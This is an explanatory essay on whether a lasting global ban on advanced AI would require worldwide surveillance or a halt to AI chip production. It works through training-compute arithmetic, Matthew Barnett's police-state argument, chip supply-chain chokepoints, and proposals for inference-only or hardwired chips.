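# Could a global police state or a permanent halt to chipmaking prevent advanced AI?

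## How advanced AI is built and what preventing it would mean

Proposals to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) aim to stop everyone, everywhere, from building AI systems far more capable than today's. Most of them rely on controlling computer chips. Building the strongest AI models takes so much computation that only large numbers of specialised chips can finish it in a reasonable time, so a government that controls the chips has some control over the models. Some people go further and argue that a ban could last only if governments ended progress in chipmaking, watched every person on Earth, or did both. How far they are right depends on how AI models are built and how long the ban would have to last.

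### The inputs to an AI model

Most people now use "AI" to mean large language models, which are programs that produce text or computer code in reply to a request. Such a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Developers start with random numbers and adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts a large body of text well. This takes chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people.

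An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly all the leading-edge ones. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that cooling and other equipment roughly double the power a site needs. A data centre with 100,000 chips therefore needs about 200 megawatts.

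The data is mostly text, which *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes as a significant share of all the text on the internet. The algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. A "mixture-of-experts" design, for instance, saves computing by using only some of the parameters for each word. Estimates of the total savings from such improvements range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting AI development.

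Few people can make improvements of this kind. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a guess of hundreds or low thousands, but says a cautious count could be much higher because the world has tens of millions of software engineers. AI is also starting to do some of this work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents (AI models that write and run software on their own) has recently doubled about every month. To the extent that AI does the research, chips replace skilled people.

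Of these inputs, chips are the easiest for governments to control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the reasons: frontier AI requires computing power, large amounts of it are easy to detect and measure, a state can physically withhold it, and few companies have it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. However, smaller clusters of chips are harder to detect.

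### Training and inference

Training is the long computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or do work. The standard unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and inference takes about two per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. For a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP. A reply of 100 tokens takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 100, or 10^14 FLOP, so the training run uses as much computation as about a trillion replies. These results match the figures Ostrovsky gives for real systems, which are around 10^26 operations to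 train a recent frontier model and around 100 trillion to answer a user.

Training a model therefore takes far more chips than running it. A developer wants the training run to finish within months, so it has to spread the work over many chips at once. One modern chip can do the arithmetic for a single reply in a fraction of a second. The limit on running a model is usually memory, because the chips have to hold all the parameters. Barnett puts the files of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte each. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen of them could hold such a model. Barnett himself gives figures of 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model and a few to run it.

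That comparison is for one copy. Serving a billion users takes many copies, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. Ostrovsky shows that the final training run took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, as current "reasoning" models do, so a limit on training alone leaves some room for progress.

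A government can look for a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips, but it is much less likely to find every place where a dozen chips run a copy of the trained model. Most proposals for a ban therefore try to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

### How many chips a training run takes

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

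Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. With the more precise 16-bit numbers it is about half that, or 9.9 × 10^14. No large training run reaches the full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption, and with 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, one H100 performs

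0.4 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

Dividing a training run's total FLOP by this number gives how many chips it needs. The table shows the results for runs of 10^26 and 10^24 FLOP. The price is based on $30,000 per chip, the figure in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* The power is based on 700 watts per chip, doubled to cover the rest of the site.

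| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed, one year, 16-bit | 80 | 8,000 |
| H100s needed, one year, 8-bit | 40 | 4,000 |
| H100s needed, 100 days, 16-bit | 290 | 29,000 |
| Price of the chips (one year, 16-bit) | $2.4 million | $240 million |
| Power of the site (one year, 16-bit) | 110 kilowatts | 11 megawatts |

A developer willing to wait a year needs little more than a quarter of the chips that a 100-day run takes, which helps anyone who wants to train a model unnoticed. Frontier models use somewhat more training compute than the right-hand column shows. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. By the same arithmetic, that would require 40,000 H100s for a year or about 146,000 for 100 days.

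### What is left to prevent

*Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes some agreement that a pause would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more computing than GPT-4, but allow smaller ones. The industry has since far exceeded that threshold. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with the computing power of a million H100 chips could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. Its median estimates put OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each above that level by the end of 2025.

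As of December 2026, AI models can do work that takes skilled people days, and they have proved major theorems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains a common measure of the length of tasks they can complete in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, METR put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, more than three working days. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted ahead of journal review) acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

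A ban cannot prevent abilities that AI already has, and no government can control the ones in open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI judged the best open-weight model to be only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. A ban could still prevent AI well beyond today's, up to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at practically all intellectual work.

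The upper end of that range is fairly clear, but the lower end is disputed. Barnett would restrain any system that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, even if the system itself were harmless. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* goes further and argues that a halt has to cover essentially all AI research and development, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. On either view, the ban would begin close to the present level of ability. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because it would involve only the largest computations, but it would also make it easier to build a dangerous model without exceeding the limit. The common compromise is a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which the rule applies. Its advantage is that the number is fixed, whereas the UN Scientific Advisory Board defines "frontier AI" as models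 that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, a standard that changes with every release.

### Pause, delay and permanent prevention

*Pause For Thought* reports that participants in the 2023 debate could not agree on what "pause" meant. The word covers at least four aims, which call for very different measures.

A short pause lasts some months and has an end date. It gives governments and developers time to test models or write rules, and it requires no change to the chip industry.

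Delaying advanced AI means making it arrive some years later than it otherwise would have. A ban can do this even if some people evade it or it eventually collapses.

An indefinite pause has no fixed end date, but it need not be permanent. Governments might lift it once researchers could show that a more capable system was safe. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book proposes a pause of roughly this kind, to prevent superintelligence "for decades". Short pauses can also become indefinite. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on its plans to extend the lives of nuclear reactors. Within months, parliament had voted to close them all.

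Permanent prevention means that nobody ever builds advanced AI. One successful project, at any date, defeats it.

A ban could usefully delay advanced AI without preventing it permanently, because any constant annual risk of breakdown, however small, means the ban will almost certainly fail eventually. If a ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need an annual risk below 0.07%. The 1% is invented, and the real risk would hardly be constant. It might fall as the ban became normal, or rise as cheaper methods put the forbidden computation within more people's reach.

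Barnett thinks governments could restrain AI progress for a few months by controlling computing alone, but that restraining it for longer would probably also require some restrictions on research.

### Better chips, new chips and existing chips

"Stopping chips" is just as ambiguous. It can mean halting development, so that factories keep making chips but never better ones, or halting production, so that no new AI chips are made. It can also mean removing existing chips by destroying them, switching them off or confining them to places where inspectors can watch them.

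Halting the development of new chip designs would do little on its own, because production of existing designs could keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the performance of a single chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year. Together, these figures imply that the number of chips added each quarter has also grown about 1.6-fold a year, and that growth would continue if designs stood still. Recent shipments of Google's chips are consistent with this. The computing power shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes to both 65% more chips and a shift towards more powerful ones.

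These rates allow a rough projection. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so if the stock at the end of that year is 100, about 67 of that was added during the year. The table projects the stock three years forward under different rules, ignoring breakages.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 100 | 267 | 683 | 1,725 |
| No better chips; factories keep expanding | 100 | 204 | 367 | 621 |
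| No better chips; factories hold output steady | 100 | 167 | 233 | 300 |
| No new chips | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If development is frozen but factories keep expanding, total computing grows sixfold in three years. Without the freeze, it would grow that much in a little under two years, so the freeze delays that growth by slightly more than a year. Even if the factories also stopped expanding, total computing would still triple in those three years.

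The history of training runs also suggests that training computing could keep growing without better chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that better chips account for only about 27% of the growth in training computing, while larger numbers of chips account for 40% and longer runs for 33%. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count. If the percentages are shares of exponential growth, training computing would still grow about 3.2-fold a year without better chips. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, but larger numbers of chips alone would nearly double the computing each year. A freeze would also help AI developers by keeping their existing chips useful for longer. Chips normally drop out of frontier training after about four years because newer ones do the work more cheaply.

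Halting production would stop the stock of AI chips from growing, and breakages would then slowly shrink it, but training could continue on the chips that remained. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could, at 40% utilisation, complete more than 200 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, or a single run about 40 times the size of Grok 4's. If nine-tenths of those chips broke down and were not replaced, the rest could still complete about twenty 10^26 FLOP runs a year. A production halt would therefore prevent advanced AI only if the chips already in use were also removed or closely supervised.

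## The argument that a lasting ban would need a police state

In the 2023 debate that *Pause For Thought* describes, Matthew Barnett argued that a long ban on advanced AI would probably require a global police state. (He is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) He meant an indefinite pause that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, and he put the chance that society would impose one at 10% to 50%. He defined advanced AI as AI that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual work.

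Some campaigners want such a pause. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore asks for "a global indefinite pause" on training models with significantly more resources than current models use.

### Barnett's premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI would make the country that builds it enormously rich, so every government would have a strong reason to break a ban or stay out of it.
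2. Computing keeps getting cheaper.
3. Algorithms keep improving, so a given level of ability takes less and less computing.
4. Training advanced AI therefore becomes cheap enough, eventually, for small groups anywhere. Once one group succeeds, others can copy the model at little cost.
5. When small groups can train advanced AI, only intrusive surveillance and policing of the whole world can stop them.

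Barnett concluded that a global police state was "plausibly the only way" to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He called this "uncertain" and said it depended on "hard-to-answer questions about humanity's ability to coordinate". He also wrote that he was "not saying AI pause advocates necessarily directly advocate for a global police state".

The argument combines two problems that need different solutions. Governments might defect from the ban, and ordinary people might become able to train the forbidden models. Barnett thought that preventing defection would probably take a world government, since states cannot even agree to get rid of tax havens. But a world government could limit itself to inspecting chip factories and data centres. It would need to watch ordinary people only once they could train the forbidden models.

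Barnett also expected policing because researchers often improve algorithms through small experiments and shared ideas, and stopping this work would mean suppressing what most people consider free speech. To illustrate the surveillance he had in mind, he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a world where everyone wears cameras and microphones.

A police state combines surveillance with punishment that has no effective legal limits. Barnett did not argue separately that universal surveillance would lead to such punishment. It plausibly would, because an authority that could watch everyone and overrule every government would have few rivals to restrain it, but the falling cost of training does not imply that outcome.

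### Earlier versions of the idea

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a related case in *Wired* (2000). He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and saw the only realistic response as "relinquishment", which meant limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. But he expected relinquishment to require verification "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories, because the technologies had so many commercial uses. He also expected people to strongly resist the loss of privacy. He hoped that scientists would help by adopting a code of ethics and reporting violations.

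In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations, an early form of Barnett's point about incentives. He also thought banning whole fields would drive them underground and leave them to the least responsible people. He preferred narrow bans, but he too expected the police to use computer-assisted surveillance.

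Anthony Berglas's *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008) proposed restricting hardware instead of knowledge. Berglas reasoned that a small team anywhere might write the decisive software, but nobody can build advanced chips in a garage. He therefore wanted governments to outlaw the production of faster computers, much as they control nuclear fuel. Ideally, they would also destroy existing processors and return to something like the desktop computers of 1990, with one megabyte of memory. He hoped for a delay of "a few decades or centuries". Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) similarly argued that Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in chips, depends on a few expensive factories that states could regulate.

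Inspectors would have to watch factories under Berglas's approach and researchers under Joy's. If Barnett is right, restricting hardware only postpones the need to watch people. By 2015, Berglas no longer believed that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

### How long higher chip prices would delay AI

Barnett starts from the price of computing, which has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Suppose a ban raises chip prices by 1,000%, to eleven times their former level. Prices then have to halve about 3.46 times to return to where they were (2^3.46 ≈ 11). That takes about 7 years if they halve every two years and about 10 if they halve every three, and Barnett's own figure was a decade.

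Much harsher restrictions would add less time than one might expect. In general,

delay = halving time × log₂(price multiple).

The effect of a hundredfold price rise would therefore last 13 to 20 years, and that of a thousandfold rise 20 to 30 years. Each further doubling of the price would add only two or three years.

Frontier training was too expensive for a small group even before the ban, so a return to the old price would not be enough. At $30,000 each, the 40,000 H100s that could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in a year cost $1.2 billion. For a group with $1 million to afford them, the price has to fall elevenfold to cancel the effect of the ban, and then another 1,200-fold. That is 13.7 halvings, which would take 27 to 41 years, close to the "few decades" in Barnett's conclusion.

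Better algorithms would shorten this considerably. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computing needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. That is about a 2.5-fold reduction each year, slightly below the range of threefold to sixtyfold in *The Closing Window*. The table combines the nine-month figure with a price of computing that halves every two and a half years.

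| What keeps improving | Time to cancel an elevenfold price rise | Time until $1 million buys the chips for a run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 9 years | 34 years |
| Algorithms only | 2.6 years | 10 years |
| Both | 2 years | 8 years |
| Neither | Never | Never |

On these numbers, compared with a case where chips and algorithms both keep improving, stopping all progress in chips delays cheap training by only about two years, while stopping all progress in algorithms delays it by 26.

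I would not read the table as a forecast, since a ban could greatly change the rates. Researchers use many chips to test new algorithms, and a ban would also take away much of their funding. The forbidden AI might also need far more computing than Grok 4. If it needed a hundred times as much, the times in the last column would rise by 17 years with better chips alone, 5 with better algorithms alone and 4 with both.

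### Whether human-level AI could need only 10^24 FLOP

These trends could also stall before training becomes cheap. Barnett thought they would go far enough, based mainly on the human brain. He estimated that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of what Grok 4 took.

The estimate builds on Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he trusted most starts from the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses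 every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

His other methods gave a wider spread. One scaled up from computer models of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and gave estimates from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP per second. Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 was enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 was needed. An H100 at full 16-bit speed performs about 10^15, so a single chip may already be fast enough to do what a brain does, if anyone had the right software and enough memory to hold it.

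Barnett did not show how he got from 10^15 FLOP per second to 10^24 FLOP in total, but he probably treated growing up as a training run of thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24. He put the price of that much computing at around $1 million, which is reasonable, since 40 to 80 H100s could do it in a year.

The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain, as the next table shows. The table assumes 30 years of learning and the same 16-bit H100s as before.

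| FLOP per second | Carlsmith's assessment | FLOP over 30 years | H100s needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of his preferred method | 10^22 | 1 |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough | 10^24 | 80 |
| 10^17 | High end of his preferred method | 10^26 | 8,000 |
| 10^21 | Less than 10% likely to be too little | 10^30 | 80 million |

A single chip would be almost impossible to find. Eighty million AI chips is about four times the number that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

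A more serious problem is that Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to run a system as capable as the brain, not to create one. He assumed the right software, "which may be very hard to create", and called creating or training such a system "a substantial further challenge". Multiplying by 30 years does not account for that challenge. Developers start a model with random numbers, but a newborn's brain already has a structure and ways of learning that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. The 10^24 FLOP figure does not include the computation for that search.

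Berglas offers a partial answer. The human genome would fit on an audio CD, and only a small part of it concerns intelligence, so he suggests that a few clever insights might be enough to build an intelligent machine. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to find, just as a safe's combination is hard to guess even though it is only a few digits long.

Present AI methods are very different from the brain's. A person who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens processes well over a thousand times as much text. The comparison somewhat understates the model's efficiency, because the model learns more languages and subjects than any human, but it suggests that people learn in a way developers have yet to reproduce.

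The true minimum could be lower than 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that a certain number is enough but not that it is the fewest possible. Barnett likewise pointed out that evolution did not design the brain to minimize the resources needed to make it. The brain is decent evidence that training with little compute is possible in principle, but almost no evidence about when, or whether, engineers will learn how to do it. That possibility is a serious worry for anyone who wants a permanent ban, but much less so for someone who wants a 30-year ban.

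### What the argument leaves open

Barnett did not claim that every ban would need a police state. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, and his premises allow a ban to work for as long as training remains expensive. Scott Alexander, who wrote *Pause For Thought*, similarly thought that a total stop might delay advanced AI by a few decades. When he entered drastic limits on computing into an online forecasting tool, the latest date he could get for the "singularity", a point of runaway AI progress, was 2070 instead of 2040.

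The premise about hardware also fails if progress in chips stops. In Barnett's example, a ban makes chips more expensive, but manufacturers continue to improve them at the historical rate. Some proposals go further. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that his ideal pause would also stop the building of the hardware most useful for large training runs. *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) calls for a halt to hardware and argues that inspectors could verify it, but could not verify limits on software or computing.

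Even a ban that only raised prices might slow the trend, because sales pay for research and chipmakers would probably lose most of their customers if prices rose elevenfold. But manufacturers would keep improving the processors in phones and games consoles unless the ban covered those too, and a small group could try to train a model on them. Algorithms could also keep improving during a halt to hardware.

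A ban could also work for a time without surveillance of everyone. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. Suppose inspectors can reliably find groups of 1,000 H100s but nothing smaller. The ban then holds until a forbidden model can be trained with about 10^25 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can perform in a year. After that, governments could search more intrusively, but they could also let the ban lapse, or lift it if researchers had learned to make advanced AI safe.

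Alexander expects they would let it lapse. He calls it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship here, because a treaty is much more likely to go unsigned or to fail than to lead to tyranny, and voters would turn against a ban that interfered with their laptops. I think this is a good objection to the prediction that a ban would produce a police state, but not to the claim that a lasting ban would need one. Barnett acknowledged that his argument might only show that an indefinite pause is infeasible.

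Alexander also doubts that strict, lasting restrictions need a police state. He notes that California has come close to banning new houses without one. But houses are visible from the street and can't be copied like computer files, so the example is more encouraging for a ban on large data centres than for a ban on training with 80 chips.

Several of Barnett's premises therefore need testing against evidence. Computing will keep getting cheaper unless governments stop chip production and prevent anyone from rebuilding it, and even then inspectors would have to deal with the chips that already exist. How quickly algorithms would improve depends on how much researchers can achieve with few chips and under legal restrictions. It is uncertain whether mass surveillance would catch small groups, and whether less intrusive measures could. The claim that states would defect assumes that the promise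 of wealth would outweigh their fear of advanced AI, including AI they built themselves.

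## Stopping the production of AI chips

Matthew Barnett's argument depends on computing continuing to get cheaper, which would stop if governments halted the production of AI chips. They could plausibly do so, because very few companies can make such chips and some production steps depend on a single supplier.

### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design chips with specialised software, laying out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. A factory called a fab then builds the chips on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern in and add the next layer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures of more than 1,000 process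 steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A wafer typically spends three months or more in the fab.

The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off the light. Glass would absorb it, so the machine focuses it with extremely smooth mirrors. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts the price of a machine at $200 million.

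A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. Memory makers therefore stack memory chips and connect them vertically to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last main step, advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and several of these stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring.

The table shows who controls the narrowest steps, with approximate market shares for 2025.

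| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all leading-edge AI chips; about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly 100% together; SK Hynix over half |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Most |

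TSMC would be easier to replace than ASML. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) lists Intel and Samsung as the two other companies whose factories could make modern AI chips, so a halt would have to cover all three.

### Whether anyone could hide a chip factory

A new leading-edge fab costs around $20 billion and needs equipment from hundreds of suppliers. Its EUV machines are hard to move in secret because shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026). They also need spare parts and regular servicing from ASML, and PauseAI reports that they have remote kill switches. Replacing these suppliers would take even a technologically advanced country over a decade, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* These are good reasons to think nobody could build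 a secret leading-edge fab today.

A secret batch of chips from a known fab is a more realistic danger, because the batch could be small. Otto and Koopmanschap conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. An H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer. If half of them work, 10,000 H100s take about 330 wafers. The largest fabs process 100,000 wafers a month, so 330 wafers is less than three hours' output.

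Chips have already reached forbidden customers from ordinary factories, where no international inspectors checked what each wafer was for. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced processors for Chinese firms' AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules.

Inspectors would have more than one chance to catch a diversion, but they would have to track wafers, memory and packaging together. Each H100 also needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so someone making 10,000 H100s would have to obtain 50,000 stacks and have them packaged without anyone noticing.

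Any agreement would also have to cover China's own factories. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is only 1% to 2% of US output, but a B300 is faster than an H100, so even the lower figure is well above Otto and Koopmanschap's limit.

### Three degrees of halt

Proposals differ in how much of the chip industry they would stop. The table lists three versions, from mildest to most severe. None of them covers existing AI chips, which would have to be dealt with separately.

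| What stops | What continues | What inspectors check | Whether other chips could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that can train new models | Chips that only run approved models, and all ordinary chips | The design of every AI chip, and how secure its restrictions are | Possibly, if someone finds a way to train on the permitted chips |
| All AI chips | Chips for phones, computers and cars | Designs, memory and packaging at advanced fabs | Partly, with gaming graphics cards |
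| All advanced chips | Older kinds of chip | Whether fabs and lithography machines are running | Partly, with older AI chips, unless the ban covers them too |

### The hardwired pause

The fullest account of the mildest version is a working paper on a "hardwired pause", published in October 2026 by more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in the Mint article. Fithian and Holliday also explained it in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

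Under one proposal, factories would switch from making training-capable chips to making inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would register the training-capable chips already in use, and inspectors would check that nobody trained frontier models on them. As inference-only chips became plentiful, owners would phase out the old ones. Scientists could still use some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that they declared and carried out openly.

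*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a risk that would grow under a ban on training alone. If the world keeps adding chips during a pause, a country that decides to cheat can catch up with the most advanced AI from before the pause faster each year. If that country's computing power grew at the recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year, a secret training run that would take twelve months at the start of the pause would take under five months a year later. Stopping the production of chips that can be used for training removes that growth in computing power.

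The researchers assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. They do not assume that the two trust each other. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might lead China to consider joining, but the full ten-year pause requires both countries. Fithian told Nautilus that suppliers could slow a superpower that refused, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than getting its agreement.

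Phasing out training-capable chips would take years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that developing and testing inference-only chips would take at least two years, and that mass production would take longer. Factories supplied two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. At that rate, they would then need another year and a half to replace the existing stock, assuming the new chips do as much useful work as the old ones. For the first three or four years, the pause would therefore depend mainly on inspectors monitoring training-capable chips.

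*Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require owners to power down any AI hardware that inspectors could not adequately verify.

### How a chip could run models but not train them

Training and inference share much of their arithmetic. In inference, the chip runs the input forward through the model, multiplying it by the weights. Training starts with the same forward pass, then compares the output with the right answer and works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass, called backpropagation, accounts for about four of the six FLOP that training takes per parameter per token.

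Training a model also needs more memory and much faster connections than running it. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including a record of recent changes, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 8 terabytes. Running it takes one terabyte or less. Chips that train copies of the model side by side have to combine their corrections after every step. For this model, the corrections come to about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, while a 100-token reply is a few hundred bytes of text. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* gives this constant sharing as the reason tens of thousands of chips have to work as one system.

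Designers could use these differences by leaving operations needed for backpropagation out of a chip, making it run only models with an approved digital signature, or limiting its connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and links to the outside that can carry text but not training data.

The most drastic option is to build a model's weights into the chip. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the Toronto company Taalas has permanently built Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, into its HC1 chip. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Researchers in China have proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

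Each HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, so at the same density a 500-billion-parameter model would need 63 chips. Customers currently have little reason to buy such hardware, because developers often replace their best models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out that a pause would solve that problem.

Limiting production to chips better suited to inference would not prevent large training runs. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US export rules for China, has plenty of memory but only about 15% of an H100's 16-bit speed. Seven H20s can therefore do about as much arithmetic as one H100, and about 54,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year. That many chips would be expensive, but a government could easily afford them.

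Scher and Thiergart doubt that engineers can do much better against a determined state. They write that making inference chips sufficiently bad at training "may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible". A skilled adversary might send the missing operations to other chips or approximate them. Researchers could also develop training methods that work on the permitted hardware. Evolution strategies, for example, make small random changes to the weights, run the model forward and keep the changes that help. They don't need a backward pass, though they are usually far less efficient than backpropagation.

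During inference, a model first reads the whole prompt, which takes intensive arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which mostly takes fast access to memory. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, report that ordinary AI chips use less than a tenth of their arithmetic capacity during the writing stage, so a chip built only for that stage can do without most of that capacity. But AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes new systems from Nvidia and from AMD that still use general-purpose AI chips to read the prompt. An inference-only chip that replaced those would need much of the arithmetic capacity that makes a chip useful for training.

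Building the model's weights into the chip avoids most of these problems, because nobody can load a new model onto a finished chip. Inspectors could compare the patterns a fab prints with those of an approved design. The HC1 accepts small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so inspectors would need rules for those too. Chips of this kind look much more promising than general-purpose chips with some functions disabled if a hardwired pause has to hold against governments.

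### Why ten years

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. Their main reason is the size of a frontier training run. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Training a model significantly beyond that would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and anyone evading the pause would have to pretend to be doing something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

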